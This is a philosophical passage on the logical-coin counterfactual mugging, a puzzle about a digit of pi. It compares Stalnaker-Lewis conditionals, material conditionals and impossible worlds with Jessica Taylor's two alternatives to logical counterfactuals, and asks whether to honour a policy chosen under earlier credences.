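On the standard theory of "what if" statements, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we consider the possible situations most like ours in which the supposition is true. If there are no such situations, every "what if" statement with that supposition counts as true. "If the digit had been even, I would have received $10,000" and "if the digit had been even, I would have received nothing" are then both true, so the theory doesn't help us decide whether to pay.

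We get an even odder result if we read "if Q, then R" as merely ruling out that Q is true and R is false. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* illustrates this with an ordinary coin that has already landed. Let Q be whichever result did not occur. Since Q is false, "if Q, then I win a billion dollars" is true on this reading, so a bet with a 50% chance of Q seems to be worth half a billion dollars. This absurd result comes from using this "if" to work out what a bet is worth, which is a mistake whether or not the false alternative is logically impossible.

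We could instead allow impossible situations and ask what would be true in the one most like ours where the digit is even. But the digit follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, so something else would have to change too. Perhaps one step of the calculation would come out differently, but there are a huge number of steps and several formulas for π. We would want the predictor's calculation to give "even" and everything else to stay the same, but the rules of arithmetic don't specify how to arrange that.

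A more modest reading is about what you or the predictor might have computed, so no arithmetical fact has to be different. Before the calculation, you had not ruled out that it would end in an even digit, and we can judge a policy by its results across the possibilities still open to you then. This makes sense of the $4,950, but only if the predictor chose the digit independently of the answer. If the predictor looked for an odd digit before approaching you, your credence that this digit was even should have been close to 0, and paying would cost you $100 for nothing. If the predictor picked a position at random, the puzzle is almost the same as the one with an ordinary coin, because the predictor really could have picked a different digit.

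In the 2020 essay "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals", Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. Taylor is mainly concerned with a reasoner that is a computer program. If the program pays in a given situation, that is a logical fact about the program, so supposing that it had refused seems to mean supposing something impossible.

Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the reasoner had acted differently. While deciding, the reasoner does not know what it will do, so it can consider each action as something it might do. After the decision, no question remains about the actions it did not take. The second alternative is to say that if the reasoner had refused, it would have been running a different program. That changes a physical fact about the reasoner rather than a fact of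 logic, much as pressing a different key on a calculator changes the result without changing arithmetic.

The second proposal helps with one part of the logical-coin puzzle, predicting whether you would pay, because we can compare a person whose brain leads them to pay with one whose brain leads them to refuse. It doesn't help with the digit, since no change to you would make it even. The first proposal applies more widely. It implies that once you know the digit is odd, there is no fact about what you would have received if it had been even. You could still have a reason to pay, but it would have to be that paying was the best policy given your earlier credences.

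The main philosophical views do little to make that alternative more real. A realist thinks the digit could not have been different. A conventionalist can imagine people with different rules, but their word "π" might not refer to π. A Wittgensteinian can say that both answers made sense before the calculation and that one of them no longer does. A Quinean who wanted the digit to be even would have to revise something much more basic than a view about π. But all of them can accept that someone who has not done the calculation should give odd and even a credence of about 0.5 each.

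The remaining question is whether to honour a policy that was best by credences you no longer have. Philosophers disagree about this for ordinary coins too, but a logical coin adds a difficulty. Before an ordinary coin is tossed, even a perfect calculator could be unsure of the result, whereas how long you are unsure of the digit depends on how fast you think. A reasoner that calculates slowly has good reason to commit to paying, but one that knew the answer as soon as it heard the question could never have valued the policy at $4,950.
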